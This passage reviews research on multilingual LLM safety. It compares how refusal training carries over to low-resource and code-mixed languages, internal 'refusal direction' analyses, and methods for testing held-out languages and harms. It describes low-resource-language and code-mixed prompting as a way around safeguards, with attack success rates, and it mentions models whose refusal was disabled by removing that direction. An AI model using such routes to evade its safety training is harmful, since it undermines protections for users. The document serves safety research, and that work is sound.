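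Shen and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the bottleneck. Before safety training, the model was about equally harmful in higher- and lower-resource languages, and a gap appeared only after it was trained on the same examples in every language. Training on the lower-resource language alone didn't close the gap. Fine-tuning on English alone cut the harmful rate in English from 86% to 43%, but fine-tuning on Kamba alone left the rate in Kamba almost unchanged, at 75% compared with 74% before. If the model barely knows Kamba, it may be unable to learn much from Kamba examples.

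Their direct test of this explanation is less convincing. They repeated the fine-tuning on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with continued pretraining on multilingual text. Its harmful rate was 2.4 points lower than Llama 2's in both the lower-resource and higher-resource languages. If a shortage of lower-resource text were the main problem, the extra pretraining should have reduced the rate more in the lower-resource languages.

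Bad translations could produce the same pattern. Shen and colleagues translated both the training data and the test prompts with a mid-sized machine translation model, which probably translates Kamba much worse than French. Zhao and colleagues later trained models on data from three translation systems of different quality and found that the results of standard methods varied considerably with the translation.

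### English-only training and toxic text

A few months after *The Language Barrier*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) reported in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* that safety training in English alone worked well in other languages. They trained several models by DPO on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation, and tested the models in 17 languages, including Korean, Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian.

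The test gives a model the beginning of a text, often an insulting one, and asks for 25 continuations of 20 tokens each. Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier, scores them. The main measure is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations is toxic. It fell from 46.8% to 3.9% for mGPT, a small multilingual model, and from 64.2% to 20.1% for Llama 3 8B. The larger models improved less, probably because the researchers updated under 2% of their parameters. The continuations also became somewhat less fluent, and the larger models' continuations became less varied.

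A model can avoid toxic text without refusing a harmful request, by changing the subject or choosing milder words. Polite, well-organised instructions for making a weapon would get a low toxicity score. Conversely, a classifier flagged many refusals as toxic in the Singlish experiment by Lim and colleagues.

### Can both results be right?

Li and colleagues found that English training transferred well, but Shen and colleagues found that it hardly transferred. The choice of model alone can't explain the difference, because both teams used Llama 2 7B. In Li and colleagues' toxicity study, the share of prompts that drew a toxic continuation from the model fell from 55.5% to 21.4%.

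The choice of languages explains part of the difference. Perspective API doesn't support languages such as Igbo or Kamba, so Li and colleagues tested only high- and medium-resource ones. But both studies included Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French. Although Llama 2 was fairly good at all four, the English-only fine-tuning by Shen and colleagues lowered their average harmful rate only from 75% to 71%, and in French the rate rose.

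The training methods also differed. Li and colleagues used DPO, while Shen and colleagues got their English-only result with supervised fine-tuning. This could matter, since Zhao and colleagues later found that DPO improved refusal in Korean much more than supervised fine-tuning on the same data. Their training data included Korean, though, so the result is weak evidence about transfer from English.

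The remaining differences, the task and how it is scored, are the most likely explanation. A model can avoid toxic text by steering away from certain words and themes, which models often represent similarly across languages, but refusing a request requires working out what the user wants. The scoring widens the difference because Li and colleagues count an off-topic continuation as a success, while Shen and colleagues leave irrelevant answers out of the harmful rate. Neither team measured both outcomes in one model, which would have tested this explanation directly.

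The studies agree that safety training works less well in languages with little pretraining text. In mGPT, toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, which had the least pretraining text of the 17 languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) adds correlational evidence that prompts in such languages connect only weakly to what a model has learned about harm in English.

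### MPO

These early results are now mostly of historical interest because later methods have done far better. Zhao and colleagues published the first of these methods, MPO (multilingual reward gap optimisation), in 2025. It uses the model's behaviour in English as a target for other languages.

The *reward gap* measures how strongly a model favours a safe response over an unsafe one:

gap = (1/|safe|) log π(safe | prompt) − (1/|unsafe|) log π(unsafe | prompt)

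Here π is the probability that the model assigns to a response, and |safe| and |unsafe| are the lengths of the two responses. Dividing by length matters because refusals tend to be short. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average gap was 1.58 in English, 0.29 in Korean and 0.04 in Bengali, and the attack success rates on the same prompts were 9%, 50% and 55%.

For each translated example, MPO minimises

(β × gap in the target language − gap in English)²

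where β is a constant, set to 1 for Llama 3.1. The English gap comes from the original model and stays fixed. A second term penalises changes to the model's internal representations of English prompts, so that it doesn't lose its existing abilities.

For each of 100 harmful English prompts, Zhao and colleagues paired the model's own refusal with an unsafe response. They translated these pairs into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili, making 700 pairs including the English ones. The table compares methods of training Llama 3.1 8B on the same pairs. It gives attack success rates in per cent, counting irrelevant answers as successful attacks.

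| Training | English | Korean | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6 | 52.4 | 49.5 | 37.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12.7 | 31.4 | 31.8 | 39.4 |
| DPO | 6.4 | 15.9 | 22.9 | 37.1 |
| MPO | 2.2 | 4.8 | 12.4 | 10.8 |

With 100 examples per language, MPO cut the attack success rate by more than two-thirds in both Bengali and Swahili. This is hard to reconcile with the strong claim that pretraining is the bottleneck. The weaker claim that safety training can't do much for a model that doesn't understand the request still holds. Qwen2.5 7B's attack success rate fell only from 98.1% to 92.4% in Swahili, where it scored 2.4 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of following ordinary instructions.

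The method's success seems to depend more on the size of the target than on where it comes from, although Zhao and colleagues credit it to using a separate English target for each example. When they replaced those targets with a constant 1.58, the average attack success rate on MultiJail was 5.1%, slightly better than the 6.0% for the full method, and the MT-Bench score was almost the same. A constant of 2.0 lowered the attack success rate to 2.1% but also lowered the average MT-Bench score from 5.2 to 4.5.

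Over-refusal is the main question the evidence leaves open. All 700 prompts were harmful, and the preferred response was always a refusal. In the Singlish study, DPO on harmful prompts alone led a model to refuse 69% of safe requests. MPO has a safeguard that DPO lacks, since its loss rises again if the gap exceeds the target, but that gap is measured only on harmful prompts. The stable MT-Bench scores make widespread refusal of ordinary requests unlikely, but they don't measure how the model treats harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

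### Learning from the model's own English answers

MPO still needs translated responses, which are expensive and often poor in lower-resource languages. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement with a method called MSD, which uses two copies of one model. The "teacher" copy receives a harmful prompt in, say, Bengali, its English version, and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. The "student" copy receives only the Bengali prompt. Training moves the student's word-by-word predictions towards the teacher's, with extra weight where the teacher's prediction is confident and the student's differs.

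The researchers trained on prompts in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali and tested on all ten MultiJail languages. The table shows Llama 3 8B's average attack success rate, again counting irrelevant answers as successes, and its percentage of correct answers on MMMLU, a set of multilingual exam questions.

| Training | Attack success | MMMLU correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2 | 48.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.5 | 17.7 |
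| DPO | 8.4 | 41.5 |
| KTO | 7.0 | 33.8 |
| MPO | 11.8 | 47.9 |
| MSD | 2.0 | 48.2 |

Supervised fine-tuning made the model safer, but it scored only 17.7% on the four-option questions in the last column, which is worse than guessing. DPO and KTO also made the model safer but clearly less capable. MPO preserved the model's ability but reduced attacks less than DPO did, whereas the study by Zhao and colleagues found that MPO reduced them more. Each team ran its rivals' methods itself and found its own method best, so the rankings are less reliable than the broad result that safety can improve greatly without much loss of general ability.

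MSD depends on the model already being safe in English and competent in the target language. With Qwen3 8B, the attack success rate in Swahili fell from 94.9% to 63.8%. Most of the remaining 63.8 points were irrelevant answers (57.1) rather than unsafe ones (6.7), because the model reasoned safely in English but then failed to write a usable Swahili reply.

Other recent methods copy refusals from a stronger model or edit a model directly. According to the review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, Zhang and colleagues trained open models on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini. Training on unfiltered refusals raised jailbreak success by up to 16.6 points because some of them were ambiguous. Shin and Hwang found that fine-tuning on ordinary Korean instructions made models less safe. They then moved layers from an English safety model into models adapted to other languages, which made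 responses on MultiJail less harmful without further training. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) alters a small set of weights linked to safety, and the review reports fewer successful attacks in lower-resource languages with little effect on reasoning.

### Mixed prompts without mixed training

Zhao and colleagues also tested their models on CSRT. None of the 700 training pairs was code-switched, and the training covered only six of CSRT's ten languages. Even so, MPO lowered Llama 3.1's attack success rate on the code-switched prompts from 18.1% to 1.6%. DPO lowered it to 5.7% and supervised fine-tuning to 13.7%.

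This is the hardest baseline for code-switched safety training to beat. A rate of 1.6% is five prompts out of 315, so adding mixed-language examples could hardly improve this model's CSRT score. A fall from 18% to 5% after code-switched training would only roughly match what ordinary DPO on translated pairs has already achieved, even though it would look impressive on its own.

However, single-language training doesn't always carry over to mixed prompts. MPO lowered Gemma 2 9B's failure rate on these prompts from 4.8% to 1.9%, but the nine other methods left it unchanged or raised it slightly. MPO lowered Qwen2.5's rate only from 34.6% to 26.4%. Qwen2.5 has the most room for improvement, but the published rate counts unsafe and irrelevant answers together. If most of its remaining failures are irrelevant answers, its comprehension of mixed prompts has to improve before more refusal examples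 can help.

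## What happens inside models when refusal weakens across languages

When a model answers a harmful request in Javanese, it may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected it and still not refused. The reply can look the same either way, but training on refusals should help more in the second case. Since 2025, several teams have looked for the cause in the numbers that models compute while processing a prompt.

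### A direction in a model's activations

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called *activations*. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a *direction* is a way of moving through that space. If harmful prompts usually lie further along some direction than harmless ones, a prompt's position along it indicates how strongly the model represents the prompt as harmful.

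The usual way to find the direction is to subtract one average from another:

r = (average activations on harmful prompts) − (average activations on harmless prompts)

Researchers compare two directions by their *cosine similarity*, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, calculated this "refusal direction" separately for different languages, using English prompts and machine translations into 13 other languages. The directions were roughly parallel in the three models they examined most closely. The paper shows these similarities only as heatmaps, but *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) gives figures for a related direction, the one that separates harmful from harmless prompts, in one multilingual model. The cosine similarity was 0.90 between English and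 Indian languages, and 0.95 among the Indian languages.

The shared direction also affects behaviour. When Wang and colleagues strengthened the English direction in Gemma 2 9B, the share of harmful prompts the model answered fell to 0% in most languages and from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. The German and Thai directions worked about as well. These results show that languages share much of the mechanism for refusal. But the tests used only harmful prompts, and strengthening the direction can also make a model refuse harmless ones, so they don't show how selectively the model would refuse.

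Wang and colleagues may also have made the directions look more alike than they are. Before calculating each one, they removed harmful prompts that the model was inclined to answer, which are the prompts on which refusal fails.

Two directions can be parallel while one signal is much weaker. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* uses a measure that captures both properties, the percentage of the English signal that another language retains:

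retained = 100 × (r_English · r_other) / (r_English · r_English)

The share of the English harm signal that another language retains equals the cosine similarity between the two harm directions, multiplied by the other direction's length and divided by the English direction's length. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, the English harm direction had a length of 37.4, compared with 22 to 25 for the Indian languages. With a cosine similarity of 0.90, the Indian languages would retain only about 53% to 60% of the English signal, even though their harm directions point almost the same way as the English one.

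### How well models separate harmful from harmless prompts

Wang and colleagues suggest that refusal weakens because models separate harmful and harmless prompts less clearly outside English. They measured this with the *silhouette score*, which is close to 1 when each group is tightly clustered and far from the other, and close to 0 when the groups overlap. The table gives the score for four languages and the percentage of 572 harmful prompts that each model did not refuse.

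| Language | Llama 3.1 8B, not refused | Separation | Qwen2.5 7B, not refused | Separation | Gemma 2 9B, not refused | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9 | 0.50 | 9.6 | 0.39 | 0.4 | 0.31 |
| German | 3.5 | 0.22 | 13.5 | 0.24 | 1.4 | 0.29 |
| Korean | 29.2 | 0.25 | 23.4 | 0.22 | 7.9 | 0.29 |
| Yoruba | 82.9 | 0.32 | 74.0 | 0.29 | 56.6 | 0.23 |

English had the best separation and the fewest failures in all three models, as the explanation predicts, but the explanation works badly for the other languages. Llama separated Korean prompts slightly better than German ones but failed to refuse eight times as many of them. Yoruba, a lower-resource language, had better separation than German in two of the models and by far the most failures. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the harmful Yoruba prompts forming a compact group, which raises the silhouette score even when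 the groups are poorly separated. If so, the score is a poor measure of what a model needs to refuse.

Yoruba was also the only clearly lower-resource language in the study. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the study with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik on a larger Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters. The model failed to refuse 25% of harmful prompts in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. Only the Belarusian direction was close to the English one, and separation was very poor in Bashkir (0.05) and Tajik (0.07). Strengthening the English direction cut failures to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik.

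Languages therefore share the refusal signal to different degrees. Belarusian may do well partly because it resembles Russian, which has far more training text, so the Belarusian result may not apply to other languages with equally little text of their own. These rates also count every reply that isn't a refusal as a failure, even an irrelevant one, so the model may have misunderstood the request in some of the Bashkir and Tajik failures.

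### Harm that a model detects but does not refuse

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested the two explanations against each other in 23 languages. The three models they studied refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages and 43.9% in six low-resource ones: Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

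Researchers calculated a harm direction from the ten high-resource languages and scored prompts in the other languages by their position along it. They then measured how often a harmful prompt scored higher than a harmless one. Chance would give 50%, and most languages were above 85%, including some in which the models rarely refused. But harmful prompts in the low-resource languages scored lower than those in high-resource languages, so fewer reached the level at which the models refuse.

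Suppose, for illustration, that harmless prompts score 0 on average, harmful English prompts 3 and harmful Javanese prompts 1.5, and that each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A model that refuses any prompt scoring above 1.5 would refuse 93% of harmful prompts in English and 50% in Javanese. A harmful Javanese prompt would still score higher than a harmless one 86% of the time.

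The same example shows that a figure of 85% still means some of the information about harm has been lost, though much of it survives. To refuse 93% of the harmful Javanese prompts, the model would have to lower its threshold to 0 and refuse half of the harmless ones.

Aziz and colleagues tried to fix the problem without training the model. They built a small classifier from the model's activations, adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language, and used it to decide when to strengthen the harm direction. Average refusal of harmful prompts in the low-resource languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, closing about half the gap with high-resource languages. Refusal of harmless prompts rose from 9.8% to 12.7%.

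The remaining failures had different causes in different models. In Gemma 2 9B, 94% were harmful prompts that the classifier had labelled harmless. In Qwen2.5 7B, 68% were prompts that the classifier had correctly labelled harmful but that the model answered anyway. The title's description of them as "action failures" therefore fits Qwen better than Gemma.

The harmful and harmless test prompts also came from different datasets, so a direction could separate them partly by topic or style. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) used a stricter comparison, pairing each of 385 harmful prompts with a harmless one of similar structure and length, changing only the harmful phrase, and translating the pairs into 17 languages. Simple classifiers trained on the activations still separated the two well in Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili, even though Qwen2.5 7B failed to refuse 96% of the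 harmful prompts in Swahili. In Yoruba and Zulu, however, the classifiers did little better than chance in the later layers, so both explanations may be right, for different languages.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* suggests why a model might detect harm without refusing. In the model it examines, the harm signal appears in the middle layers. The change that produces a refusal grows through the late layers and points in an almost unrelated direction (cosine similarity of at most 0.10). Training could therefore improve one step without improving the other.

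### Attribution evidence from code-mixed prompts

Most of this evidence concerns prompts in a single language. In *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations*, first released in 2025, Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, a Mistral model and phi-4B on prompts that mixed English with Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, German, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian or Spanish. Across the models and languages, the attack success rate rose from about 9% for English prompts to 69% for mixed ones. GPT-4o graded the responses, and native speakers who checked samples disagreed with its grading on 17% of the Hindi responses and 20% of the Bengali ones.

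*Attribution* methods estimate how much each input word affects a model's output. Banerjee and colleagues compared these estimates for the English and mixed-language versions of each prompt. When the model answered the English version safely but the mixed version harmfully, the words that signalled harm had much less influence in the mixed version. The estimates changed little when both answers were safe or both were harmful.

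One example is a prejudiced question about immigrants and the environment. The words "destruction", "immigrants" and "waste" had attribution scores of about 0.9 in English, but the scores were 0.4 to 0.6 lower in the Bengali-English version. All three words were still in English, so the model must have recognised them. It may have struggled to interpret them within a mostly Bengali sentence, or it may have understood the sentence without connecting it with refusal.

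The attribution scores don't show whether the model complies because the harmful words lose influence, or whether the words lose influence because the model complies. A refusal depends heavily on the words that made the request objectionable, while a harmful answer depends on the details of what the user asked for, so complying could itself reduce the harmful words' influence. This is hard to rule out because the researchers found the change by comparing cases in which the model's behaviour differed.

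The researchers also translated selected words in otherwise English questions. For Mistral with Bengali, 64% of fully mixed prompts drew harmful answers, compared with 28% when only the most toxic word was in Bengali. Translating less toxic words had a larger effect. They conclude that the context around the toxic words matters more than the words themselves. But some translations changed the question. In one, "psychopaths" became a Bengali word for mad people, and the model answered about them instead. When a translation makes a question milder in this way, a harmless answer is not evidence that the model recognised the original harm.

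*Minionese* appears to contradict this result. Ifebi and colleagues kept each prompt in English except for the phrase that made it harmful, and Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse 82% of the prompts with Yoruba phrases and 85% of those with Zulu phrases. They suggest that switching disrupts how the model identifies the language. A simpler possibility is that Llama couldn't interpret the Yoruba or Zulu phrases and responded only to the harmless English around them. The scoring could hide such misunderstandings because it counted any coherent reply that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack, whereas Banerjee and colleagues counted only harmful answers.

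For languages that models know better, comprehension problems seem too small to explain a rise from 9% to 69%. *Evaluating Cross-lingual Knowledge Consistency in Code-Mixed vis-a-vis Indian Languages using IndicKLAR* tested nine open models on factual questions. Accuracy in an Indian language alone was up to 50 percentage points lower than in English, but accuracy on code-mixed questions was within about five points of English. Yadav (2026), in *Competence Collapse in Code-Mixed Generation*, found a somewhat larger loss of about 11% in the quality of Hindi-English answers.

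Harmful prompts may cause more confusion than factual questions do. In Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break*, a model given code-mixed harmful prompts sometimes replied in the wrong language, treated the prompt as a translation task or wrote incoherent text. In *Code-Switching as a Safety Failure Mode in Large Language Models*, Jamil and Rafi (2026) tested prompts that mixed English and Roman Urdu (Urdu in Latin letters). They blame gaps in safety training for the failures they found, because instruction-tuned and reasoning models did better. But those models may also understand mixed text better, so poor comprehension could also explain the failures.

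Banerjee and colleagues propose translation as a remedy and report that it recovers roughly 80% of the safety lost to code-mixing. If that means 80% of the rise in attack success, the rate would fall from 69% to about 21%, still more than twice the English rate. Translation into English would help whether the model had misunderstood the prompt or had understood it without refusing, so the remedy's success doesn't show which of these happened. Translation also leaves the model's training unchanged.

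### What each explanation predicts for code-switched training

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on harmful and harmless prompts that mix Korean and English, then tests it in Korean and Javanese.

If models refuse less mainly because other languages trigger a shared refusal signal too weakly, the training should carry over broadly, and relatively few examples might be enough. Strengthening the link between harm and refusal in Korean would also strengthen it in Javanese, without the model learning any more Javanese. But code-switched examples would have no obvious advantage over translated ones, since both would act on the same signal. The gains should be smallest in languages such as Bashkir and Tajik, where the signal is barely shared.

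If refusal weakens mainly because the model doesn't understand the words, it should improve only where comprehension does. Training on Korean-English mixtures could help in Korean but would do little for Javanese. Mixed text could help even if it contains no refusals, by linking words across languages as the curriculum was meant to do. Shen and colleagues found that safety training barely worked in Kamba, a language their model hardly knew, which fits this prediction.

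Aziz and colleagues partly tested the prediction of broad transfer, but without code-switched training. They adjusted their classifier with examples from one low-resource language and tested it in others. The table gives the average F1 score, here on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Same language | Other low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.912 | 0.908 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.843 | 0.792 |
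| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.804 | 0.628 |

The adjustment carried over almost completely in Gemma and fairly well in Qwen, but much less well in Llama. This supports the idea of a shared signal in at least two models. However, the test measured how well a separate classifier recognised harm, whereas fine-tuning changes the model itself, with less predictable effects.

There is even less direct evidence for the prediction that refusal improves only when comprehension does. The code-switching curriculum produced small gains in both Korean comprehension and refusal, which fit either explanation.

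Nobody appears to have tested either prediction directly. A direct test would involve training one model on code-switched refusals and another on the same refusals in ordinary Korean, then comparing their comprehension and refusal in Korean and Javanese. If the first model refused harmful Javanese prompts more often, without understanding Javanese any better or refusing more harmless requests, that would favour the explanation that the refusal signal is weakly triggered. If refusal improved only in Korean, with a matching rise in Korean comprehension, that would favour the other explanation.

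## Whether gains reach languages and harms left out of training

After training on Korean requests for help with fraud, a model should refuse other Korean requests for such help more often. But developers can't write examples for every language and kind of harm, so safety training is much more useful if it also improves refusal in those it left out. If a training set contains only Korean and English prompts about fraud and weapons, a researcher could test the model under four conditions.

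| | Harm in the training set | Held-out harm |
|---|---|---|
| Language in the training set | Korean prompts about fraud | Korean prompts about stalking |
| Held-out language | Javanese prompts about fraud | Javanese prompts about stalking |

Improvement on the Korean fraud prompts would show only that the training worked as intended. The Javanese fraud prompts test transfer between languages, the Korean stalking prompts test transfer between harms, and the Javanese stalking prompts test both at once.

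### What each study left out

Two studies held out languages on a larger scale than earlier work. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) trained Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests in different combinations of 12 European languages. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) trained several models in 44 languages and tested them in 60. The table compares these with other training studies, and its last column shows whether the researchers measured refusal of harmless prompts.

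| Study | Languages trained | Languages tested | Harms trained | Harms tested | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoo and colleagues (curriculum) | Korean, English | The same, and mixtures of the two | None | MultiJail, CSRT | No |
| Lim and colleagues | Singlish | Singlish, English | Toxic content | Toxic content | Yes, in Singlish |
| Kabir and colleagues (classifier) | Bangla in three forms | The same | Six sources | The same six | Yes, mostly product complaints |
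| Deng and colleagues | Ten | The same ten | 15 generated requests | MultiJail | No |
| Li and colleagues | English | 17 | Toxic text | Toxic text | No |
| Zhao and colleagues | Seven | Trained languages, and mixtures of ten | 100 harmful prompts | MultiJail, CSRT | No |
| Qin and colleagues | English, Chinese, Arabic, Bengali | The same, and six others | XSafety | MultiJail, PKU-SafeRLHF | No |
| *MrGuard* (classifier) | Five | The same, and three others per test set | Aegis 2.0 | Five other datasets | Not reported separately |
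| Krasnodębska and colleagues | One to 12 European languages | All 12 | 14 categories | The same 14 | No |
| Neuwinger and colleagues | 44 | The same, and 16 others | WildGuardMix | HarmBench | Yes |

None of these studies left a category of harm out of training and then tested on it. The three that trained on mixed-language text also didn't test on a clearly new language. Lim and colleagues tested only whether gains from training on Singlish carried over to standard English. The evidence on languages left out of training therefore comes from studies that trained without code-switching.

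### Held-out languages

Neuwinger and colleagues used a language model to replace the harmful phrases in English prompts with placeholders and translate the rest. The model then filled the placeholders with new phrases in each language, some harmful and some harmless. The researchers fine-tuned other models on refusals and helpful answers to these prompts, then applied DPO. The next table gives average attack success rates, in per cent, on translated prompts from a separate dataset.

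| Model | 43 trained languages, before | After | 16 held-out languages, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.2 | 1.1 | 11.0 | 2.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3 | 2.8 | 15.1 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0 | 2.0 | 16.0 | 2.1 |

The gains carried over almost completely. Apertus had the largest remaining gap, at 1.2 points, mostly because of Zulu and Hausa. Its unsafe answers fell only from 12.4% to 9.7% in Zulu and from 11.1% to 6.9% in Hausa. Without those two languages, the held-out average would be 1.4%. In Yoruba, which was in the training set, unsafe answers fell from 26.7% to 1.2%. Training examples in a language may matter most when the model has seen little text in that language.

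However, including a language in training doesn't guarantee improvement. Olmo's rate of unsafe answers in Amharic, another language used in training, rose from 5.8% to 23.1%. The initial rate may have been low because the original model knew too little Amharic to give a usable harmful answer.

After training, Llama refused more harmless prompts in the held-out languages. Its refusal rate rose from 4.0% to 6.8% across those languages, and from 2.9% to 13.3% in Welsh, but stayed at about 5% in the trained languages. Llama may have learned to refuse suspicious-looking prompts in new languages without learning equally well which ones were harmless. Apertus refused fewer harmless prompts after training in both groups of languages. Human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked, so some of these refusals were probably justified.

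Krasnodębska and colleagues started with copies of Llama 3.1 in which other developers had disabled refusal by removing the refusal direction. The 8-billion-parameter copy gave unsafe answers to 59.4% of harmful prompts. After it was trained on a single language, this rate averaged 3.2% in that language and 10.3% in the other eleven.

The training language mattered a great deal. English training left an average of 2.5% of prompts with unsafe answers, and it worked better on Latvian prompts than Latvian training did (6.2% compared with 8.1%). Latvian training left 35% of English prompts with unsafe answers. But the English-trained model often stopped replying in the user's language. The share of replies in the right language dropped by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian.

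After English-only safety training, 9.1% of the 70-billion-parameter version's answers were still unsafe in six languages that the paper classes as low-resource, including Polish and Latvian. After training on all 12 languages, 0.8% were unsafe. The researchers conclude that English alone is not enough, but the 12-language training set was also 12 times as large, which may explain part of the difference.

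Qin and colleagues included languages with much less text. The table shows Llama 3 8B's average attack success rate on MultiJail, with Swahili listed separately from the other held-out languages (Italian, Vietnamese, Korean, Thai and Javanese).

| Training | Four trained languages | Five held-out languages | Swahili (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7 | 20.8 | 69.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.0 | 3.6 | 50.8 |
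| DPO | 3.2 | 3.6 | 53.3 |
| MSD | 1.3 | 2.2 | 4.1 |

Across the five held-out languages, all three methods worked about as well as in the trained ones, but only self-distillation (MSD) worked in Swahili. A study that held out Korean and Thai but not Swahili would have missed this. In another model, Qwen3 8B, supervised fine-tuning lowered the rate in Korean from 13.3% to 5.7% but raised it in Javanese from 19.7% to 35.9%. The Javanese rate fell slightly on a second set of prompts, so the increase may depend on which prompts are used.

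Neuwinger and colleagues ran MultiJail on a public model trained on the European refusal data. Its attack success rate in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, which were not in that data, was 0.0%, compared with 4.3% for the original Llama 3.1. But the training data had no harmless prompts, so the score could reflect over-refusal.

The same test showed no benefit from MPO, for which Zhao and colleagues had reported large gains. The public MPO model averaged 5.1% in the three languages, slightly worse than the original model. Zhao and colleagues counted irrelevant answers as successful attacks and this test did not, so some of MPO's reported gain may have come from a drop in irrelevant answers.

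Classifiers can also carry over to new languages. *MrGuard*, which was trained on English, Arabic, Spanish, Chinese and Russian prompts, had an F1 score of 97.4 on MultiJail in those languages and 96.2 in three others. If the test contained only harmful prompts, it missed about 5% and 7% of them. Aegis 2.0, a classifier built from the same base model and English data, scored 53.0 and 19.1. MrGuard added both multilingual examples and training in step-by-step reasoning, so it's unclear from this comparison which helped.

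*Towards Truly Multilingual ASR* (2026) tested whether code-switched training carries over to new language pairs in speech recognition, using English, Korean, Japanese and German. Fine-tuning on mixed speech in some pairs helped only partly with the others. Understanding a request is a different task from transcribing it, but the result is a reason not to assume that Korean-English training would work on Javanese-English prompts.

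### Held-out harms

Categories of harm are hard to separate. A request for a phishing email involves both fraud and privacy, so a training set without any prompts labelled "privacy" may still contain prompts about privacy. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes a stricter method. To test whether gains on fraud carry over to privacy, for example, a researcher would keep only the fraud examples that don't also involve privacy, check them by hand, and remove any privacy test prompts that also involve fraud. The researchers ran a comparison only when at least 50 examples remained.

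They used these sets to choose which weights to remove from a model, not to train it to refuse. They conclude that models produce different kinds of harmful answers through a shared mechanism. This gives some reason to expect safety training on one kind of harm to carry over to others.

*The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) suggests that the transfer would be incomplete. It separates a model's internal signal for one category of harm into a part that overlaps with harm in general and a remainder. If *c* is the direction for the category and *g* the direction for general harm, then

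remainder = c − [(c · g) / (g · g)] g

The remainder is unrelated to general harm at the layer where the researchers measured it, but it could still cause refusals, more strongly in some of the three models they tested than in others. Training on fraud might therefore improve refusal of stalking requests through the shared part but miss whatever is specific to stalking.

Prompts about local events and groups come closest to testing a new language and a new harm together. Neuwinger and colleagues replaced generic details in their prompts with local ones. The training set probably contained few of these local details. Before training, attacks using the generic and local versions succeeded about equally often, but fewer than half of the requests that succeeded in either version succeeded in both. In the held-out languages, training lowered the attack success rate on the local versions from 13.7%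 to 0.1% for Apertus and from 10.5% to 1.3% for Llama.

However, the requests were not of a new kind. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* found that models represent a literal translation and a localised version of a prompt very similarly. Changing the name of an extremist group, for example, may make a prompt more realistic without making the harm new to the model.

### How overlap can hide

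**Related languages.** Bosnian was one of the 16 held-out languages in the study by Neuwinger and colleagues, but the training set included Croatian and Serbian, which Bosnian speakers can easily read. Having a close relative in the training set made surprisingly little difference. After training, Apertus's attack success rate averaged 1.5% across the eight held-out languages with a close relative and 1.4% across the six without one, which included Basque and Georgian. These averages exclude Hausa and Zulu.

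How closely languages were related seemed to matter more when Krasnodębska and colleagues trained on one language at a time. After training on Portuguese, the model gave unsafe answers to 2.1% of Spanish prompts and 23.7% of Slovak ones. After training on Slovak, the rates were 4.6% in Czech and 17.1% in Slovenian. Testing the Portuguese-trained model only in Spanish would greatly overstate how far the gains reach.

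A model may recognise a harmful word in a new language because it has the same spelling in a trained one. This can't explain Apertus's results in Armenian and Georgian, which have their own alphabets and had attack success rates of 1.1% and 1.3% after training. Shared words are a bigger concern in mixed text, because a model trained on Korean-English prompts has already been trained on half of the vocabulary in a Javanese-English prompt. A fair test would need a new pair without English, such as Javanese and Indonesian, as well as prompts entirely in Javanese.

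Many multilingual datasets consist of one set of English prompts translated into several languages. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026), for example, translated the same 802 English prompts and safe responses to make its training data. If researchers translate the prompts before splitting them at random, the Korean version of a request can end up in the training set and the Javanese version in the test set. The model would then be tested in a new language on a request it had already seen in training.

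Kabir and colleagues avoided this by keeping all versions of a prompt on the same side of the split. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* used separate datasets to change the model and to test it. Separate datasets can still contain nearly identical requests, because many include a request for instructions on making a bomb. Researchers should therefore also search for close matches.

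A language or harm can be missing from the new training set but present in a model's original safety training. In the European study, training on a few thousand English refusals may have partly restored behaviour that Llama had learned in other languages before someone disabled it. The experiment can't distinguish this from new learning.

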